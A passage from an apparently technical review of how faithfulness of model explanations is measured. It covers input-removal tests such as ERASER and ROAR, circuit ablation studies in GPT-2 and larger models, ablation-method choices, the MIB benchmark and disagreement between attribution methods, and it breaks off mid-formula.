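DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language tasks, proposed a similar pair of measures for text. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted class, and let r be the words that an explanation picks out. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive. Without the chosen words its confidence falls to 55%, and with only those words it is 90%. Comprehensiveness is the first drop from 95%, or 0.40, and sufficiency is the second, or 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency, because a small drop means the chosen words are nearly enough to produce the prediction. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and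 50% of words.

They also measured how well each method's scores agreed with passages that people had marked as evidence. These are the results for film reviews:

| Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

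Attention agreed most closely with people, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, so the most plausible explanation was not the most faithful by this measure. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention scored only slightly higher than random scores on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) and did worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

Safety researchers now apply the same pair of tests inside networks. Barez and colleagues measure the necessity and sufficiency of internal components, much as DeYoung and colleagues test words.

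### Redundant features

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that matter. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two smoke detectors is triggered:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

Both detectors are triggered, so x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the output is 1. Removing a feature means setting it to 0. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both changes it to 0.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compare several ways of turning such results into scores. The simplest is the effect of removing one feature from the full input, which is zero for both detectors. Another is the effect of adding one feature to an empty input, which is 1 for both. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. With two features, the first one's value is

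φ₁ = ½ [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)] + ½ [f(1, 1) − f(0, 1)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

and the second's is also ½. Now suppose that the alarm has a third input, x₃, which it ignores:

| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one feature | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The single-removal scores don't distinguish the detectors from the ignored input. They correctly show that the alarm would still have sounded with only one detector removed, but they don't show which inputs the alarm responds to. The deletion curve does better because it removes features cumulatively. If x₁ and x₂ are removed first, the outputs are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the area under the curve is 0.5. If x₃ is removed first, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the area is about 0.83.

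The example also shows why researchers need both of DeYoung and colleagues' measures. An explanation that names only x₁ has a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because x₁ alone sets off the alarm. But its comprehensiveness score is also 0, the same as for an explanation that names no relevant inputs.

Shapley values have a firmer theoretical basis than the other scores because only they satisfy a particular list of axioms. Calculating them exactly for d features requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets, so researchers usually estimate them from a sample. In an experiment on census data, Covert and colleagues found that single-removal scores differed from several of the alternatives. They suspected that the model's output was saturated when most features were present, as it is for the alarm.

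### What replaces a removed feature

Most models can't run with an input missing, so removing a feature means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can reverse the result. The two-neuron lender gives Rosa, who has one late payment, a score of 6. Replacing her late payments with zero raises the score to 12, so her record appears to have lowered her score by 6 points. If the researcher instead uses the average applicant's late payments, and that average is two, the score falls to −4, so her record appears to have raised her score by 10 points. Both results are correct, but the first compares Rosa with an applicant who has no late payments and the second with one who has two.

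Covert and colleagues show that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and RISE, differ only in how they remove features, which output they measure and how they summarise the effects. They list more than a dozen ways to remove a feature. The main ones have different drawbacks:

- *A fixed value*, such as zero or grey, may be meaningful to the model. A zero in the late-payments column means a clean record.
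- *Blurring* leaves large shapes visible. A blurred mountain is still recognisable, so the information is only partly gone.
- *Values from other cases* can create impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.
- *Values that fit the remaining features* avoid such combinations but are hard to compute. They can also make a feature seem important when the model ignores it. If a model uses only income, but late payments help to predict income, late payments will get some of the credit.

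Covert and colleagues argue that only the last approach is consistent with the rules of probability. They concede that other approaches may be better for someone who wants to know how the model calculates its predictions, as safety researchers usually do.

Petsiuk and colleagues filled in missing pixels differently for their insertion and deletion curves. They started insertion from a blurred image because an oval patch on a plain background might look like a balloon to the classifier. They used a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. Binder and colleagues still used blurred patches in their occlusion test, to keep the altered images closer to real ones.

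Even a sensible replacement for the removed features usually produces an input unlike anything in the training data. The prediction may then change because the model has lost information or because the altered input is so unusual, and Wang and colleagues note that these causes are hard to separate.

### ROAR: retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this problem could be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information the task required was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

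Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A researcher computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. A better map should make the new network less accurate. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels from three sets of photographs. In a companion test, they kept the top pixels and removed the rest. They compared 18 ways of scoring pixels with a random ranking and an edge detector. They trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, about 2,700 in total.

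The table gives accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels, so lower is better:

| Ranking | Food 101 (dishes) | Birdsnap (bird species) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradient | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.14 | 65.02 |
| SmoothGrad, with scores squared before averaging | 8.34 | 12.40 |
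| VarGrad (variance of the noisy gradients) | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients all did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues report that this held at every level of removal, but their full results contain small exceptions. For example, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

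The failure came partly from the signs of the scores. Ranking from highest to lowest puts pixels with strongly negative scores last, even though they may affect the prediction as much as those with positive scores. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, the three methods did slightly better than random, a much milder failure than the one in the table.

The last two methods may also have done well partly because of the shape of their maps. They tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels, which a retrained network can partly reconstruct from their neighbours. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with those of the best methods. Smoothing adds no information about the model, so a fair test shouldn't reward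 it this much. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, both in ROAR and in a later variant called ROAD. It says mechanistic interpretability needs sound benchmarks too, and it lists studies using ROAR from as late as 2025.

### The objection that ROAR tests a different model

ROAR tests an explanation of one model by removing the inputs the explanation ranks highest and training a new model on the rest. Suppose a dataset has two identical columns and a model uses only the first. A correct explanation attributes the model's output entirely to that column. When ROAR removes it, the new model learns from the second column and accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct explanation scores poorly.

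Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained model differs from the original, but argued that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model. They added that testing several levels of removal would reveal redundancy as a sudden drop in accuracy. This defends ROAR when accuracy falls, but if accuracy stays the same, the explanation may still be right.

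Hooker and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty with artificial data. All 16 features contained the same noise, but only four carried information about the label. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, as the worst possible ranking would. A linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held up until they began removing the informative features. They concluded that the test without retraining was misleading.

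However, the original model probably did use the 12 features. A linear model can separate the label from the shared noise by using the uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it, much as headphones cancel noise with a microphone that picks up the surroundings. Removing those features stops the cancellation, so the fall in accuracy reflects the model's use of them. ROAR measures which features contain information about the label that isn't available elsewhere, so an auditor who wants to know what a particular model relies on needs a different test.

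### Training the model on incomplete inputs

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) objected to unfamiliar inputs because the results may depend on accidents of training. Suppose someone trains a model to classify single words as positive or negative, then "removes" a word by replacing it with a special mask token. The model never saw that token during this training, so its output for the token depends largely on its starting weights and settings. Every importance score then depends on them too, though people expect such scores to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase, Xie and Bansal rejected the usual argument against unfamiliar inputs, that they leave the cause of a change in the prediction unclear, because when the model is fixed, only the input has changed.

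Their remedy is to add a copy of each training example with most of its words removed at random. Researchers can then test the same model that people use, and they can evaluate a single explanation, which ROAR can't do. The extra training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from ordinary models. Blocking attention to the words and replacing them with the mask token generally reduced accuracy the least. Averaging over plausible substitutes from a language model, which is close to the approach Covert and colleagues favour in theory, was often more than 10 points worse. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but plausible substitutes can also lower accuracy by changing the meaning.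 For example, replacing "brilliant" with "dull" can produce an ordinary review with the opposite label.

On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set with the best sufficiency. Given only those words, ordinary models were about 1.5 points more confident than with the full text, while models also trained on incomplete texts were about 15 points less confident. Much of the method's success with ordinary models had come from their erratic behaviour on fragments of text.

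With the same limit on computation, this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Only a more systematic search that Hase and colleagues designed consistently beat random search. Both searches optimise the test score directly, so these results show how far LIME falls short of the best achievable score, but not that the words the searches select are a better explanation for a person.

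Someone auditing a finished large language model usually can't retrain it even once, so neither remedy is practical. They can still try several replacements and compare each result with that of a random ranking of the inputs. If different replacements favor different explanations, the test doesn't show which explanation is more faithful.

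## Ablation tests for circuits

Researchers who study circuits run the same kind of removal test inside the network. They ablate every component outside the proposed circuit, run what remains on the task, and compare its output with the full model's. If the circuit carries out the behaviour, the output should hardly change.

Ablation results are harder to interpret inside a network than at its input. Deleting a pixel leaves the other pixels unchanged, but ablating a component changes the inputs to later components, and some of them compensate in ways that mask the effect.

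### Scoring a circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, measure a circuit's faithfulness as

(circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full-model score − fully ablated score)

The fully ablated score is the model's score when researchers replace every component. Subtracting it excludes performance that would remain without the circuit. A result of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's score, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

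Suppose a model scores 4.0 on a task, the circuit alone scores 3.5, and the fully ablated model scores 0.5. The circuit recovers 3.0 of the 3.5 points between the fully ablated model and the full model, so its faithfulness is 0.86. A second researcher tests the same circuit but replaces the ablated activations with different values. The circuit now scores 2.0 and the fully ablated model scores −0.5, so the circuit's faithfulness is 2.5/4.5, or 0.56.

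### A circuit for indirect objects

The most studied circuit in a language model picks the right name to finish a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability in GPT-2 small to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a group called *name movers* copies the remaining name to the output.

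The researchers measured performance as the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. This difference averaged 3.56 for the full model. They ablated a head by replacing its activation with the activation's average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what is constant across the sentences, such as the fact that a name should come next.

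Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Write F(M) for the model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's.

- *Faithfulness* requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- *Circuit completeness* requires the circuit to contain every component the model uses for the task. A faithful circuit can fail this if the model has two redundant pathways, like the alarm with two smoke detectors, and the circuit includes only one. The test is to ablate the same set of heads K in both the circuit and the model. The gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K.
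- *Minimality* requires every head to matter. For each head v, there should be some set K such that ablating v as well as K makes a clear difference to the circuit.

The circuit passed the minimality test, but some heads passed only narrowly, with an effect of about 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness was harder to establish because there are too many possible sets of heads to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but when the researchers built sets head by head to maximize the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore lacks something the model can use, which Wang and colleagues couldn't identify.

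Circuits need to be tested for completeness as well as faithfulness. A simpler circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit, so it would rank higher on faithfulness alone. Ablating random sets of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete.

The best evidence for the circuit may be a prediction that involved no ablation. If the model works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 ranked the wrong name higher from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit.

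### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the right name instead. The researchers included eight of these *backup name movers* in their circuit and suspected that they came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They had the model complete factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and how far that logit fell when they ablated the layer. The logit should fall by at least the layer's direct contribution, because ablation may disrupt later layers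 too, but for most layers and statements it fell by less.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Some later layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. This compensation was only partial on average, but because of it, a small ablation effect doesn't prove a component is unimportant.

Backup heads differ from redundancy in the input because a backup head may do little until the ablation, whereas both smoke detectors are on before anyone removes one. A complete circuit must still include the backups, even if the intact model hardly uses them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) count the absence of dormant backups among the assumptions behind activation patching. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section stating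 such assumptions.

### Automated search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a long series of experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC:

1. Start at the output and consider each connection into it in turn.
2. Replace what passes along the connection with its value on a corrupted input, which resembles the original but lacks the information the task needs.
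3. Delete the connection permanently if this moves the predictions further from the full model's by less than a chosen threshold.
4. Do the same for each earlier component, working back to the input.

One test of ACDC used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

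ACDC tends to miss heads that lower the right answer's score, and its results depend heavily on the settings. It also tests connections one at a time. If two pathways were redundant, it would delete the first one it tested because the second still worked, then keep the second, leaving a circuit that is faithful but incomplete.

Conmy and colleagues also ran a version of the randomization test, applying ACDC and two other methods to a network with reset weights. All three did better on the trained network. But the other two could also find fairly good circuits in the reset one, which suggests that they're more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

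### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness score measures whether researchers have found the right components, but not whether they understand what those components do. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests both. The researcher specifies what each component is supposed to compute, and an algorithm then swaps activations between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap shouldn't matter.

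Suppose a network takes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B checks whether the second is above 3, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the algorithm can take A's activation from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. It can take the activation of any component that isn't part of the hypothesis from any input. The algorithm works back from the output and makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows. If performance falls, the hypothesis is incomplete.

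This is more demanding than an ordinary circuit test because it can reject an explanation that identifies the right components but misdescribes them. Redwood Research acknowledges that some wrong hypotheses still pass, since the method checks only whether a component groups inputs as hypothesized. For instance, it can't distinguish "above 3" from "not above 3", because both divide the inputs into the same two groups. The full version is also often impractical for large models, because the number of paths to test grows exponentially with the number of layers.

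### What replaces an ablated component

Redwood Research replaced a component's activations with ones from other inputs because zeros and averages may be values the network never produces. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter, they usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work with zeros in its place.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing a component's activation with one from another input also causes problems. Ablation can hurt a model's performance by *deletion*, which removes information the model needs, or by *spoofing*, which inserts false information, but only the harm from deletion reflects the component's importance. With spoofing, a head's replacement activation might come from a sentence about Gary and lead later components to process the current sentence as if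 it were about Gary.

Their alternative, *optimal ablation*, replaces component A with the constant that does the least harm on average:

a* = argminₐ E[L(M_A(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M_A(x, a) is its output with A fixed at a, and L measures how much they differ. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about any particular one. Li and Janson compared the methods on single components of GPT-2 small, using the task with indirect objects:

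| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Harm under optimal ablation as a share of harm under this method | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | The average over the task's inputs | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | The value on another input chosen at random | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | The value on a matched input without the key information | 88.9% | 1 |
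| Optimal | The least harmful constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The shares are for the median component, for which zero ablation did about nine times as much harm as optimal ablation. By Li and Janson's argument, spoofing caused all of the extra harm. Counterfactual ablation comes close to optimal ablation, but someone has to design matched inputs for each task, which may be impossible for more general behaviour.

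The choice of ablation method also matters for whole circuits. The best circuits with 1,000 connections differed from the full model 88% less under optimal ablation than under resample ablation, and 32% less than under counterfactual ablation. However, optimal ablation may make a circuit look better than it is. Researchers fit the constants to make the circuit's output match the model's, and a constant can carry general information about the task, such as that the answer is a name. This information may account for part of the circuit's performance.

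### How much scores depend on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in designing an ablation test. These include the replacement value, whether to ablate components or connections, and whether to ablate at every token. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all the same choices.

They then retested the circuit for indirect objects, whose original score was 87%:

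- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score. In the version that best matched the circuit as Wang and colleagues had described it, the median was well over 100%.
- Using activations from individual sentences with three names, instead of averages, lowered it.
- Ablating at every token, instead of only where the circuit's description called for it, also lowered it.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

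The last choice can change the result substantially. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

Scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. An average can therefore hide complete failures. For example, with zero ablation, a circuit containing only neuron A in the lender's network has a faithfulness of 1 for Rosa and 0 for Karl.

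Miller and colleagues explain part of the variation with a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a program, so its workings were known. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection, but resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones, so the circuit can omit it. ACDC had seemed to fail on this model because Conmy and colleagues compared its resample-based circuits with the correct circuit for zero ablation. When compared with the correct circuit for resample ablation, ACDC and the other two methods recovered it perfectly.

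Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers who want the circuit for indirect objects to include whatever makes the model produce a name should use zero ablation, while those who take that for granted should use mean ablation. This makes the differences between scores easier to understand, but readers can learn little from a faithfulness of 87% unless they know how the researchers measured it.

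### Comparing circuits with random ones

A good score is also hard to interpret without knowing how random circuits score. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, found that the circuits for identifying indirect objects and predicting later years were not arbitrary, since they were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

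Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests. For *equivalence*, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. For *independence*, the performance of what remains after ablating the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's performance. For *minimality*, removing any connection in the circuit should have a larger effect than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

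| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Repeated text | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Variable names in Python documentation | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect objects | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later years | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The circuits that did better came from very small models. Researchers could delete about half of the connections in the circuit for predicting later years, and about 20% in the circuit for identifying indirect objects, without making either less faithful. Wang and colleagues had found every head in their circuit necessary, but they tested whole heads and could look for a set K that made each one matter. Shi and colleagues tested individual connections against a random baseline.

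The equivalence test is very strict, because a circuit fails if it does slightly worse than the model on every sentence. The independence test may be too lenient. A circuit passes if the researchers find no significant relationship, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their test misses a real one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods for finding circuits rather than single circuits. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections. If f is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, one of the benchmark's measures is

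∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

This is the area between the circuit's curve and a perfect score of 1, so lower is better. Like the deletion curve for images, it doesn't require choosing a single size. A companion measure, the area under f, is higher for circuits that outperform the full model because they leave out harmful components. Mueller and colleagues separated the two because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for both aims.

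These are some results for the first measure. "Gradient estimates" approximate the effect of patching each connection.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gradient estimates, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Gradient estimates, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
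| Gradient estimates, optimal ablation | 0.30 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients, counterfactual ablation | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Information flow routes, a method without interventions | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The method that did best on average across the benchmark adapts integrated gradients from input attribution. Most methods easily beat random circuits.

The advantage of counterfactual ablation is weaker evidence for the method because the benchmark also uses it to score the circuits. Mueller and colleagues built one model with a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the right connections highest. On this model, gradient estimates scored 0.78 with mean ablation, 0.77 with optimal ablation and 0.73 with counterfactual ablation. Patching each connection exactly should be more accurate than estimating the effects, but it scored 0.28, below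 the 0.44 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it used fewer examples and tested connections one at a time.

The measure also gives little weight to small circuits, which people have the best chance of understanding. If a method's circuits failed completely with less than 3% of the connections and were perfect with more, the method would score 0.03, about as good as the best results for GPT-2. Conmy and colleagues counted 1,041 connections, roughly 3% of the total, in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand.

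Later work has used the benchmark to improve the methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition in which two of the most effective strategies were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

Circuits may still depend on the exact wording of the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used gradient estimates to find circuits, each with 5% of GPT-2's connections, for identifying indirect objects. A circuit found on sentences about two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. The circuit found on sentences about three people scored −0.85 on those same sentences, so poor transfer doesn't fully explain the low scores. Other methods or larger circuits may do better.

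### Lessons from input removal

Circuit researchers have adopted most of the lessons from input-removal tests, and sometimes credit the earlier work. Miller and colleagues cite Jacovi and Goldberg for the view that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and Li and Janson relate their method to the statistical literature on variable importance. Circuit researchers were concerned about redundancy from the start, as Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion shows. They adopted random circuits as a baseline and curves over many circuit sizes later, although input-removal tests had used the equivalents of both for years.

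Circuit ablation tests have only a partial counterpart to retraining. The equivalent of ROAR would be to retrain the model without the ablated components. The network could then adapt to their absence, but the objection to ROAR would be stronger here, because the remaining components could relearn the behaviour and make the circuit look unnecessary. Optimal ablation avoids this by fitting only the replacement values and leaving the weights unchanged, so it still tests the original network.

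Hase, Xie and Bansal instead proposed training the model on incomplete inputs from the beginning. Dropout does something similar for internal components. But if Wang and colleagues were right that dropout encourages backup heads, a model trained with dropout would cope better with ablation, and ablation would reveal less about which components it normally uses.

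## Disagreement between attribution methods and the impossibility theorems

Two feature attributions can contradict each other even when both are computed correctly, partly because the scores depend on more than the model's predictions. In two 2017 studies, changes that seemed too minor to affect an explanation greatly altered the saliency maps.

### Shifted and perturbed inputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same vector m to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where b is a constant called the bias. If every x becomes x + m, subtracting w·m from the bias leaves the neuron's value unchanged:

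w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Suppose the two-neuron lender starts recording income as the amount above 3, so Rosa's income of 4 becomes 1, and adjusts both neurons to match. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but some of the attributions change. The table gives Rosa's scores for income and late payments:

| Method | Old records | New records |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3, −6 | 3, −6 |
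| Gradient × input | 12, −6 | 3, −6 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with zeros in both columns | 12, −6 | 3, −6 |
| Integrated gradients, compared with an applicant who has no income and no late payments | 12, −6 | 12, −6 |

With zeros as the reference, income scores higher than late payments under the old records but lower under the new ones. A zero in the new income column means an income of 3, so the method now compares Rosa with a different applicant.

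Kindermans and colleagues compared two networks on handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient × input and integrated gradients with a reference of zeros gave different ones. Using a black reference image instead made the integrated-gradients maps identical for this shift. But when they added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform constant, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated-gradients maps with either reference.

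"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" concludes that a reliable method should ignore any shift in the inputs that the model ignores. Guided backpropagation meets this requirement but fails the randomization test, so meeting it is little evidence that a method is reliable. Integrated gradients fails the requirement largely because of the choice of reference. Shifting the reference along with the inputs restores the original map, even when the shift is a checkerboard pattern.

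Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered images without changing the network. They took 512 photographs that the network classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. An algorithm searched for changes that would move the saliency map without changing the predicted label. In one photograph of a truck, it moved the highlighted area to a cloud above. Even random changes of this size replaced more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels on average, for all three attribution methods they tested.

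Changing the image by δ changes the gradient by approximately Hδ, where H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. H is zero in a linear model, so the gradient is the same everywhere, but the gradient can change abruptly in a network whose output bends sharply. For example, for a loan applicant with one late payment, neuron B switches on when income falls below 3. The gradient is (3, −6) at an income of 3.01 and (5, −12) at 2.99, although the score falls only from 3.03 to 2.95.

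Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient is correct for both inputs, because the network's sensitivity has changed between them. Their result is therefore not evidence that gradient maps are unfaithful. It counts against Jacovi and Goldberg's second assumption, that a good explanation should stay similar between near-identical inputs, because a stable map of an unstable network would be misleading. Still, a doctor who uses a single map to choose where to take a biopsy could choose differently after an invisible change in the scan.

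### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare scores, because each method has its own scale. They instead compared which features ranked highest, their order and the signs of their scores.

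Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The last column compares Rosa's gradient (3, −6) with her integrated gradients (12, −6), ranking features by the size of their scores and counting both as top features:

| Measure | What it compares | Result for Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that appear in both explanations | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank | 0 |
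| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Order of a chosen set of features | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs from that set in the same order | 0 |

They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients. The data covered criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

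In the data on defendants and loan applicants, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when they scored pixels.

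The figures for text are low partly because text has more features to rank. Two random orderings give a feature the same rank one time in seven for the defendants, who have seven features, but only about one time in 44 for a news item of average length. Krishna and colleagues also suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, though, because the methods also disagreed about logistic regression, one of the simplest models.

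To find out how people settle such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 researchers and practitioners. Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their answers. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. Three kinds of reason came up most:

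- One method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for data in tables (23%).

None of these reasons involves checking an explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition also favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and could hide the surprising behaviour that an explanation should reveal.

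Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules such as using a favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and two suggested a metric such as fidelity. The study's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

The later survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that little had changed by 2026. Its respondents named 16 feature-attribution techniques. About half chose their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it.

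*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This might help if the training makes the model simpler around each input. But agreement alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods can make the same mistake.

### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, traced the disagreements to the inputs that each method considers. They showed that eight popular methods all fit a linear model g to the original model f around the input x₀, by solving

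g* = argmin_g E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

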